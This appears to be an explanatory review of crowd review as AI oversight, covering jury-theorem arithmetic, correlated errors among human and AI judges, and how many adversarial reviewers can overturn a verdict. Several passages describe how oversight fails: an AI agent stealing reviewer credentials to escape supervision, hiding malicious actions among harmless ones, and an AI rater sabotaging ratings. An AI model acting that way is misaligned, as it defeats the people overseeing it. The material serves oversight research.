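# Crowds of reviewers as oversight of AI, and what happens when some reviewers are adversarial

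## Why many reviewers are asked to judge AI outputs

Crowd review is a way of supervising AI systems. Many people or AI models judge the same work, and a rule combines their judgments into one verdict. Each person or model that gives a verdict, score or preference is called a reviewer, and the combined result is called the aggregate. Crowd review is part of scalable oversight, a wider field of methods for using limited human judgment to supervise AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly.

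Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to rewrite the program that calculates drug doses on its wards. By the next day, the system has produced forty thousand lines of code and an eighty-page report on why the new doses are safe. A pharmacist can judge the doses but not the code. A software engineer can read the code, though not nearly all of it in the time available, and knows little about kidney function. A statistician is needed to judge whether the tests in the report support its conclusions. Nobody on the staff can check both the code and the report in full, and finding an outsider who could would take longer than the AI system took to produce them.

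### Volume, expertise and attention

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Suppose a model's time horizon is three working days. It fails half the time on tasks of that length, so someone still has to check the result, and redoing the work would take a skilled person about three days.

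Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" for two somewhat different problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give both standard definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The first, from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), is making effective use of limited human oversight in training. The second, from Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prefer "amplified oversight" for the second problem, because "scalable" can also mean covering many inputs.

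Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to be the first thing to overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In the leading open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, output rose while human review comments per line fell. Comments per line are only a rough measure of review, since clean code attracts few comments, but the decline fits what people inside the labs describe. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, for example, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

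Experts are also scarce. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long worked solutions in which experts had marked the errors, and they describe such labels as expensive and slow to produce. Before any reviewer could be tested, expert annotators screened 319 solutions to deliberately difficult medical questions and passed only 222 as unambiguous and ready to use.

A reviewer may also tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who must approve or block a coding agent's actions, such as deleting files or deploying a program. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, after which reliability drops by two percentage points with each further item until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 items and a test set of 125 actions, sending the reviewer everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only 64% of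 the actions reduced that to 42%, including some dangerous actions that the filtering software approved without review. An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, one malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the percentages describe only the model.

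A crowd reduces the load on each reviewer, but by less than its size suggests, because several reviewers judge each item. Five reviewers who can each judge 25 actions could cover the 125 actions once, but getting three votes on every action would take fifteen.

### What a crowd adds

When reviewers make different mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel in a vote. Condorcet's theorem on majority voting makes this intuition exact. Jain and colleagues observed the effect on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They paid members of the public, unscreened for fact-checking skill, to research each sentence and say whether it was accurate. Single ratings matched reference labels from more careful human raters 75.1% of the time, while the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence matched them 80.6% of the time.

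Reviewers also know different things. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider a diagnosis that no single doctor can confirm. A cardiologist may still be able to say that the illness is not a heart disease. Their procedure takes multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option falls in one specialist's field. For each question it picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is the right one. A "no" rules out one option. An AI system that answered correctly cannot have chosen the ruled-out option, while a wrong answer coincides with it one time in K − 1. So if the system avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of these questions, the estimate of its accuracy A is

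A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 0.7. Ruling out an option is weaker evidence than confirming one, so at that accuracy the procedure needs about 3.9 times as many expert answers as it would if experts could name the correct option. The procedure also assumes that specialists do not wrongly reject their own option. Because it measures accuracy over many questions and does not settle any single one, the hospital would learn how often its AI system is right, which is useful, but not whether this program is safe.

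Reviewers from the public save money because they charge less per hour than specialists, but the saving is easy to overstate. At the pace Jain and colleagues recorded, about 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours. Much of the saving has to come from choosing which items to send to a crowd.

Using many reviewers also prevents any one person from deciding the verdict alone. A single reviewer who is bribed controls the verdict, but a bribed member of a panel of nine can change a majority verdict only if the other eight are evenly split.

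A different reason to ask many reviewers is to represent what people want. How blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user, for example, depends on people's wishes. Jain and colleagues call human preferences a slice of the data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. A person's hurried answer may not reflect what they value, but an AI system's predictions of human preferences must ultimately be checked against human judgment.

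Accuracy means different things for facts and preferences. Whether a dose is toxic doesn't depend on what reviewers believe, and averaging their errors and pooling their expertise can bring their combined judgment closer to the correct answer. An aggregate of preferences can be accurate only about a specified population. For example, a poll can misreport what a hospital's nurses want from a chatbot, but if the nurses are split 60 to 40, the minority isn't mistaken. Cost and the dispersal of power matter for both kinds of question.

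Many judgments mix fact and preference. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three personas, and the pragmatic persona called 87 safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. A majority vote among them would produce a label that looks like a fact about the action but is partly a choice about whose risk tolerance to adopt.

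### From assignment to use

Some crowds of reviewers are paid annotators, and others are volunteers, such as the people who rate explanatory notes on the social network X, some of which AI systems now write. Chatbot users also review AI outputs when they vote for the better of two answers. A panel may consist entirely of AI models, or of one model sampled many times. Mixed teams are also common. For *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers, ten human reviewers judged the tasks, two to a task, alongside a separate quality-control team and an AI agent that audited the same material. Reviewers' findings depend a good deal on what they are asked to look for. The human reviewers found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews, while the auditing agent, whose job was to find fault, returned 448 findings on 99 tasks.

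Whatever the form, a verdict passes through assignment, judgment, aggregation and use, and the Google DeepMind study shows how much rides on each.

Jain and colleagues used an AI rater's confidence to decide which sentences to send to people. The rater searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence 50 times, and they took its most frequent rating as its answer. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that answer. Alone, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose that threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, though a range of other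 thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

What a reviewer sees when judging an output matters as much as who the reviewer is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a human rater might always defer to an AI assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing separate groups different parts of an AI rater's work. Seeing the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Also seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people measurably less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

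With evidence on screen and a majority vote over the answers, the combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked unassisted in an earlier wave of the experiment. Part of that gain may have come from practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted people had improved enough to bring the combined system to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made results worse.

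A final score doesn't show the choices made in combining reviewers' ratings. Raters in this study could call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and the analysis counted both labels as inaccurate, along with tied votes. How much such choices matter depends on how the score is used. A wrong score in an evaluation misleads whoever reads it, but if the score is used in training, the AI system learns from it and may learn to produce work that only looks good to reviewers.

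People would presumably outperform a stronger AI rater on fewer sentences than they did the one in this study. Jain and colleagues still expect to need humans, partly because of preferences and partly because a capable AI rater might sabotage the rating process. Human reviewers might sabotage it too.

### What reviewers want, and who can reach them

An honest reviewer reports what they believe, but may be wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors, which voting does not cancel. They reanalyzed earlier, more hopeful experiments and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A careless reviewer may not mean to mislead anyone, but answers without examining the output, out of boredom or because the job pays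 by the item.

Strategic reviewers choose answers for their effect on the outcome or on their own reward. For instance, if pay depends on agreeing with the others, they guess what the others will write. Adversarial reviewers try to make the aggregate wrong, either on every item or only on chosen ones. Targeting chosen items is harder to notice because the rest of the reviewer's record looks good. Reviewers of either type are coordinated when they plan their answers together or when one actor controls several accounts.

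*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as an IT system and looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Several of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. On the account the paper adopts, effective overseers understand the AI system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and have fitting intentions. An attacker can corrupt those intentions by bribing reviewers or placing a malicious recruit on the staff, and can use threats to take away reviewers' control over their actions. A stolen password lets someone else act in a reviewer's name. Poor working conditions can also wear down motivation without any attacker. Possible attackers include criminals seeking a ransom, foreign governments, and an AI agent that obtains a reviewer's credentials to escape supervision.

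Ditz and colleagues identify three points of entry for an attacker: the login of the AI system's users, the login of the reviewers, and the access that the reviewers' superiors have. Their analysis concerns appointed staff, and using a crowd instead changes the risk differently at each point. Through the users' login, an attacker can feed the AI system hidden instructions that alter its behavior, and every reviewer then judges from the same false information. A crowd helps most against attacks through the reviewers' login, because one stolen account yields only one vote. If the platform lets anyone register, however, an attacker can open accounts instead of stealing them. Adding reviewers does nothing against a superior who sends them all the same slanted guideline.

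Other methods of scalable oversight rely on different assumptions. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. Neither debater has to be honest, as long as a capable opponent can expose a false answer to the judge. Amplification splits a hard question into parts that limited workers or models can handle. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one version, iterated amplification, as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler ones that humans can supervise and recombine. Amplification depends on faithful work on the parts, because one wrong answer can make the final answer wrong.

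## How honest votes combine and what shared mistakes cost

In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. His jury theorem covers the simplest kind of review, a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every reviewer has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that reviewers err independently. Independence means that one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't make another reviewer any more or less likely to get it wrong.

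With an odd number n of reviewers, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. Take reviewers who are right 60% of the time. Among three of them, all are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. Eleven reviewers reach 75%, and 101 reach 98%.

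The share of correct votes averages 60% whatever the size of the crowd, but it varies less in larger crowds. Its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points with eleven votes and 5 points with 101. The majority is wrong only when the share falls below 50%, which is common with eleven votes but rare with 101.

By the same arithmetic, adding reviewers makes the majority verdict less accurate when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time with eleven reviewers and 2% of the time with 101. A persuasive wrong answer can push even competent reviewers below half, because p, the chance that a reviewer is right, depends on the item as well as the reviewer. Someone who judges nine reports in ten correctly may still be fooled by two-thirds of those in which a polished explanation hides an error.

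Condorcet's requirement that voters be equally skilled is easier to drop. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a 1989 proof that a large crowd still converges on the truth if its members' average accuracy is above one half. In a small crowd, weak members can make the majority vote much less accurate. Suppose five reviewers are right 70% of the time and six are right 45% of the time. A majority vote of all eleven is right 67% of the time, while a vote of the five better reviewers alone would be right 84% of the time. Karge proposes that reviewers learn from feedback on past items how reliable they are, and abstain unless they are confident of doing better than chance. This preserves the theorem's guarantee for large crowds, but somebody has to know the right answers to those past items, and Karge still assumes that reviewers err independently.

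### What correlated votes are worth

Reviewers read the same textbooks, find the same search results and follow the same guidelines. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reject Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent for this reason and prove a more modest theorem, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". In *Jury theorems*, Spiekermann distinguishes two claims, that larger groups do better than smaller ones and that a huge group is practically certain to be right. The second claim mostly fails when reviewers share evidence.

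Suppose four items in five are ordinary, and each reviewer judges them correctly 70% of the time. The fifth is misleading, and each reviewer gets it right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%, and reviewers still vote without consulting each other. But a large crowd gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading item wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

| Number of votes | Each right 60% of the time, independent | Each right 40% of the time, independent | Right 60% on average, one item in five misleading |
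|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

With eleven votes, the crowd that faces misleading items performs almost exactly like Condorcet's. An overseer who tested a small panel, found the expected improvement and then paid for a hundred reviewers would therefore gain less accuracy than they expected.

The effective number of votes puts a figure on this loss. It is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of that score. Let r be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average of k such scores has variance

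(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A crowd of k reviewers counts as k votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1. For r between 0 and 1, the number of votes it counts as rises toward 1/r as k grows but never exceeds it.

In the example with misleading items, two reviewers both err on 20% of items, whereas independent reviewers would both err on 16%. Dividing the excess of 0.04 by the variance of 0.24 gives an error correlation of r = 1/6, so no number of reviewers can provide more than the equivalent of six independent votes. Eleven reviewers provide the equivalent of 4.1, and 101 provide 5.7.

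The formula, though, gives the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would have the same variance, not the number whose majority would be equally accurate. Six independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time would reach only about 70% by majority vote, compared with 80% for the large correlated crowd. The effective number shows how quickly extra votes become redundant, but a crowd's accuracy has to be measured directly.

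### Human crowds

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, collected an unusually complete set of human votes. Each of 376 people judged the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld digital calculator was made in the 1960s. Half the claims were true, and people had 20 seconds to judge each one by clicking on a scale from 0% to 100%.

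A randomly chosen person was right about 62% of the time, while majority votes of ten or more people were right nearly 70% of the time. This gain is much smaller than Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters. If each voter were right 62% of the time, a majority vote of eleven would be right 80% of the time, and a majority vote of a hundred would almost never be wrong.

The majority vote lost some accuracy because it treats "51% likely" and "99% likely" as the same answer. Averaging the stated probabilities gave about 73% accuracy with ten people and 75% with a hundred. A statistical model that also estimated how each person used the scale, without seeing any correct answers, reached about 83% with fifty or more people.

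Stinson and colleagues also found a direct sign that people's evidence was not independent. Multiplying the odds implied by each person's probability, which is the right way to pool independent evidence, made the crowd far too confident. Averaging the log-odds, which treats everyone as drawing on the same evidence, made it too cautious. The right level of confidence was between the two, and they suggest dividing by an estimated effective number of independent ratings.

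Honest people can also come to share a mistake while checking for it. In their main confirmation-bias experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The AI was right on 75% of the questions. After the research, participants were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. The same thing happened with a later wave of participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer.

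People who saw only the AI's answer ended at 74% accuracy. Those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to research ended at 73%. Ten people who worked without AI help also ended at 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 assisted participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, the standard deviation was 4 points. Independent errors alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on 48 questions, so these people probably tended to miss the same questions.

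Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, but the difference in spread matters more for a crowd than the equal averages do. A majority vote can correct individual mistakes when people research alone and make different ones, but if everyone follows the AI, the vote repeats the AI's mistakes.

In an earlier experiment in the same series, 192 participants questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, in conversation and reached 71% accuracy, below the 75% the model achieved alone. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. That group did better than the rest on questions where the model was wrong, which offers a little hope, but it did no better overall. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results concern these simple procedures and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Both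 AI models are now old, but the weakness is in the human reviewers, who have better reason to defer to a more accurate AI.

### Nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent a panel of AI models is. Such a panel looks like an easy way to avoid shared human habits, because models from different companies run separately and without fatigue, and were trained on somewhat different data. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

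The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used two collections of such items and a third in which the judge picks the more plausible explanation of a short story. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the truth. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each collection, split equally among those on which people had disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

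To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another at each of the three levels of human disagreement, then simulated each judge's vote separately using those rates. In a further test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI responses, and the correct choices were fixed in advance.

| Test | Panel majority | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges | Effective votes, nine AI judges | Effective votes, ten people |
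|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, first collection (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Inference, second collection (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Plausible explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| Preferred response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 | not estimated |

On the first collection, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes for nine judges (k = 9), and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. Five judges already supplied 1.96.

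Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong but they split between the two wrong labels, so all nine judges were wrong on 51 items in total.

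Using judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly worsened the results, lowering the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely changed the result. The best of the stable weighting methods closed 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy.

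The first collection treats the human majority as the truth, so many of the individual "errors" are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge missed, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had sided with the panel. But the correlation persists on clearer items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, which does not rely on a human majority from the study.

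The comparison with people is much less reliable. Kohli had no record of which person gave which label, so the human figures come from drawing ten labels at random from the 100 on each item. More fundamentally, those same 100 people defined the right answer. If most of them share a misconception about an item, the method counts it as correct, so it cannot detect the kind of shared human error that would lower the human score the most. People may well be less alike than these models, but their figures of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 are probably too high.

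The 22-point shortfall on the first collection also needs a qualification, because Kohli's simulation measures difficulty only by human disagreement. If an item is easy for people but hard for language models in general, the simulation treats it as ordinary and counts the judges' shared failure on it as correlation. The distinction doesn't matter to an overseer, since the votes are redundant either way, but it means the models could fail together without sharing anything as specific as a false belief.

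All nine judges date from 2024 and 2025, and every task was a choice among two or three labels. Newer models may err less often, but that does not mean their errors would be less correlated. Of the four tests, the panel was most accurate on RewardBench, where its votes were worth least. Kohli leaves open whether reviewing code or assessing a long report would produce more varied mistakes than labelling sentences does.

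### Polling when nobody can check the answer

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether collecting more votes makes AI answers more truthful. They asked five openly available models yes/no questions, sampling each model 25 times per question, and also pooled the answers into a crowd of 125 votes. The questions covered reading-based facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training data ended.

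The researchers tried five ways of combining the answers. They took the majority vote, took the most confident answer, weighted votes by stated confidence, weighted votes by predicted popularity, and applied the "surprisingly popular" rule, which favors an answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. No rule consistently beat a single answer across the tests. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as guessing.

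Results for individual models show that repeated sampling adds little. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered 74.8% of the factual questions correctly in single samples and 77.0% by majority vote. A majority of 25 independent votes at that accuracy would have been right more than 99% of the time. On yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, majority voting lowered the model's accuracy from 28.2% to 25.1%. Independent votes would have lowered it to about 1%, as the jury theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong. Voting changed accuracy so little in both cases because the model mostly repeated its answers.

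Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they learned the same facts. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told the models to respond to each with A, B, C or D, though no response could be correct. Some pairs of models still agreed well beyond chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35, so shared knowledge cannot fully explain agreement between models. A common habit, such as choosing a letter that happens to appear in the string, would be enough to produce agreement on these strings. The test does not show how many of the models' errors on real questions come from guessing.

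The null result on accuracy is less firm than the evidence of correlation. The study used 100 questions in each of three tests and only 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. With 100 questions, the margin of error was around eight to ten percentage points either way, so a useful gain could easily be missed. One model, GPT-oss-20B, did improve from 74.0% to 79.9% on the factual questions, about the same gain that Google DeepMind's human raters got from voting. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because its makers favored questions that leading models of the time got wrong. The five models had between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and were not the strongest available.

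*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the work presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, keeps the first version's main conclusion and its suggested practical use for polling. Agreement among models can help identify questions that need a search for evidence, a software tool or a human, but it does not prove that an answer is correct.

### Where AI crowds do help

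The best-known success of voting is in mathematics. In a method called self-consistency, a model works through a problem many times and gives its most frequent final answer, which often improves accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that repeated sampling works in mathematics because external checkers can filter out wrong answers. This explains why more candidate answers help when a checker exists, but not why self-consistency works, since that method only counts votes.

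A more likely explanation is that wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another. If a model finds the right number 40% of the time and its errors are spread over a dozen other numbers, the right number wins easily. On a yes/no question, the other 60% of votes all go to the same wrong answer, which therefore wins. In this respect, yes/no questions are the least favorable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose them as the most favorable.

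Their own measurements on mathematics fit this account, though the scatter of wrong answers varied a good deal. On competition problems from the AIME, the most common wrong answer made up between 20% and 63% of a model's wrong responses, depending on the model. On MATH, a generally easier set, it made up 65% to 87%. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

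Crowds of AI models can also help when someone has past answers to learn from. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the probability of events that people had bet on at Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training data ended. Douven scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

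The plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than forecasting 50% every time. A logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241 and beat every individual model. Its weights followed how independent a model's errors were from the others' (rank correlation 0.48) and had little to do with the model's accuracy. An inaccurate model with unusual errors was therefore more useful than an accurate one whose errors matched the others'. Nine models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

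The improvement is real but small, since 0.241 is barely better than 0.25. Some of it may come from caution. Douven found that a formula that uses only two of the models, and can never produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, did almost as well, at 0.243. But the learned weights did add some information. Given one statement that came true and one that did not, the regression ranked them correctly 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance. The human market did much better than the models. On a larger set of 208 questions, its Brier score at the date when the newest models' training data ended was 0.132, half that of the models' average.

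Kohli's panel still did better than a judge chosen at random would on average. On the first collection, its majority vote scored 72.0%, while its individual judges averaged 67.5%. The best judge matched the panel, but identifying that judge required knowing the right answers. An overseer without an answer key may therefore reasonably prefer a panel of three or five judges to an arbitrary model, provided that nobody treats the judges' agreement as proof.

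Mixing people and models is promising for the same reason that Douven's unusual forecasters were useful. Google DeepMind's human raters, for example, were less accurate than an AI overall but beat it on the sentences where it was unsure. People add most when they look at the evidence before they see the AI's verdict, because the confirmation-bias experiments suggest that seeing the verdict can make their errors more like the model's. Letting AI reviewers confer has a similar danger. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small, older models revise their opinions after seeing another model's. In simulations based on four of them, large populations became confident in false claims through these exchanges.

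### Coordination that nobody planned

Suppose the hospital sends its AI-written dosing program to nine AI reviewers, and all nine learned from sources that give an outdated dose limit for patients with weak kidneys. Each reviewer honestly approves the dose, and the program passes nine to zero, as it would if one attacker controlled all nine accounts.

A majority rule counts votes regardless of why they agree. Coordinated reviewers defeat it by making the same errors, and a shared source of error has the same effect. In a small example, Kohli's judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 items, though the models exchanged no messages and no one gained from the result.

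An overseer can look for coordinated accounts by their payments, login times or sudden changes in behavior, and remove them. Honest reviewers who share a mistake leave no such traces. Their records may be excellent, and replacing them with others from the same background does not correct the mistake. Rules that discount outlying votes can make matters worse, because they discount the one reviewer who knows the current dose limit. Information from outside the shared source helps, such as a test on cases with known answers, the latest dosing guideline, or a reviewer who learned the subject differently.

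The reviewers' training also determines where their shared mistakes occur, whereas an attacker can choose a target, and the danger grows when the attacker knows where the honest reviewers are weak. On a panel of nine independent and competent reviewers, an attacker might need to control five votes to be sure of a false verdict. If three honest reviewers already believe the falsehood, the attacker needs only two.

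## How many coordinated reviewers can overturn a verdict

On a panel of nine, an attacker can count how many reviewers they need to overturn a verdict. In a large crowd, the outcome depends on the share of votes the attacker controls and on how often the honest reviewers are right.

### The threshold in a large crowd

Suppose a share a of the reviewers always votes for the wrong answer. The rest are honest, err independently and are each right with probability p. In a large crowd, correct votes make up very nearly (1 − a)p of the total, so the majority is right only while

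(1 − a)p > 1/2, or equivalently a < 1 − 1/(2p).

The same limit follows from counting how many honest reviewers one adversary cancels. An honest reviewer adds, on average, p correct votes and 1 − p wrong ones, a net gain of 2p − 1. At p = 0.6 the net gain is a fifth of a vote, so one adversary's wrong vote cancels five honest reviewers.

| Honest reviewers are right | Honest reviewers one adversary cancels | Adversarial share that defeats a large vote | Accuracy of 101 votes, no adversaries | With 11 adversaries | With 21 adversaries |
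|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 17% | 98% | 77% | 28% |
| 75% | 2 | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 90% | 1.25 | 44% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Adding reviewers improves accuracy only when the adversarial share is below the threshold. If honest reviewers are right 60% of the time and 11 of 101 reviewers are adversarial, expanding to 1,001 reviewers with the same adversarial share raises accuracy from 77% to 99%. If 21 of the 101 are adversarial, the same expansion lowers accuracy from 28% to 4%.

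Adversaries who want faulty work to pass don't need to know which items are faulty, because they can vote to approve everything. On faulty items, only honest reviewers who spot the fault vote to reject, and their votes make up (1 − a)p of the total, so the threshold is the same. On sound items, the adversaries' votes are correct, which gives them a respectable record.

The threshold varies from item to item because p does. On an item that honest reviewers get right only 55% of the time, coordinated reviewers need to make up only 9% of the crowd to overturn the verdict. Correlated errors, like those that left Kohli's nine AI judges worth about two votes, create such items without any effort by the attacker.

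A cleverer way of counting the votes wouldn't help much. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) studies two groups with opposed interests, such as landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax whose effect on rents is uncertain. Each voter has a private hunch about the effect, and voters can plan together. If hunches are correct with the same probability p whichever way the tax works, the majority group is sure of getting the outcome it wants only when its share of voters exceeds 1/(2p). This is the threshold above, expressed as the majority's share instead of the minority's. Under mild assumptions, no rule that treats all voters alike can do better.

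Another rule can do somewhat better than majority voting when hunches are more accurate in one case than in the other. In one of their examples, voters are right 75% of the time if the tax raises rents and 50% of the time if it lowers them. Majority voting then withstands an opposing group of up to 17%, while a rule that Deng and colleagues designed withstands up to 20%. Under this rule, voters report which side they are on, what their hunch is and how common they expect each hunch to be, and the last answer is used to correct for the imbalance.

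*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) reaches the same limit under harsher assumptions. Its adversaries know the truth, see the honest reports and collude, and honest experts' errors may be correlated in any way. When a question's two answers are equally likely beforehand and experts are equally good at recognizing either one, the paper's limit on the adversarial share reduces to 1 − 1/(2p). Above that share, the best worst-case rule is to ignore the experts and give a fixed answer.

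### Reviewers who vote at random

Careless reviewers do far less harm. If a share b of the crowd votes by coin toss, the expected share of correct votes is (1 − b)p + b/2, which is above one half whenever p is. Replacing the 21 adversaries in the crowd of 101 with 21 coin-tossers raises accuracy at p = 0.6 from 28% to about 95%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses an extreme case, the miracle of aggregation, in which nearly everyone votes at random, a small fixed share is always right, and a large enough crowd still reaches the right verdict. But if half the reviewers guess, the expected margin halves, and the crowd needs roughly four times as many votes to reach the same accuracy.

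Guo and Kong compared random and adversarial reviewers in a test with 100 image classifiers. Each was trained on part of a standard image collection and judged whether an image belonged to a given class, such as cats. They then added classifiers that either answered at random or always opposed the honest majority. The random ones did not change the majority verdict on average. Majority voting still reached about 96% accuracy against the opposing ones, but mainly because the honest classifiers were individually accurate enough to give the correct answer a wide margin.

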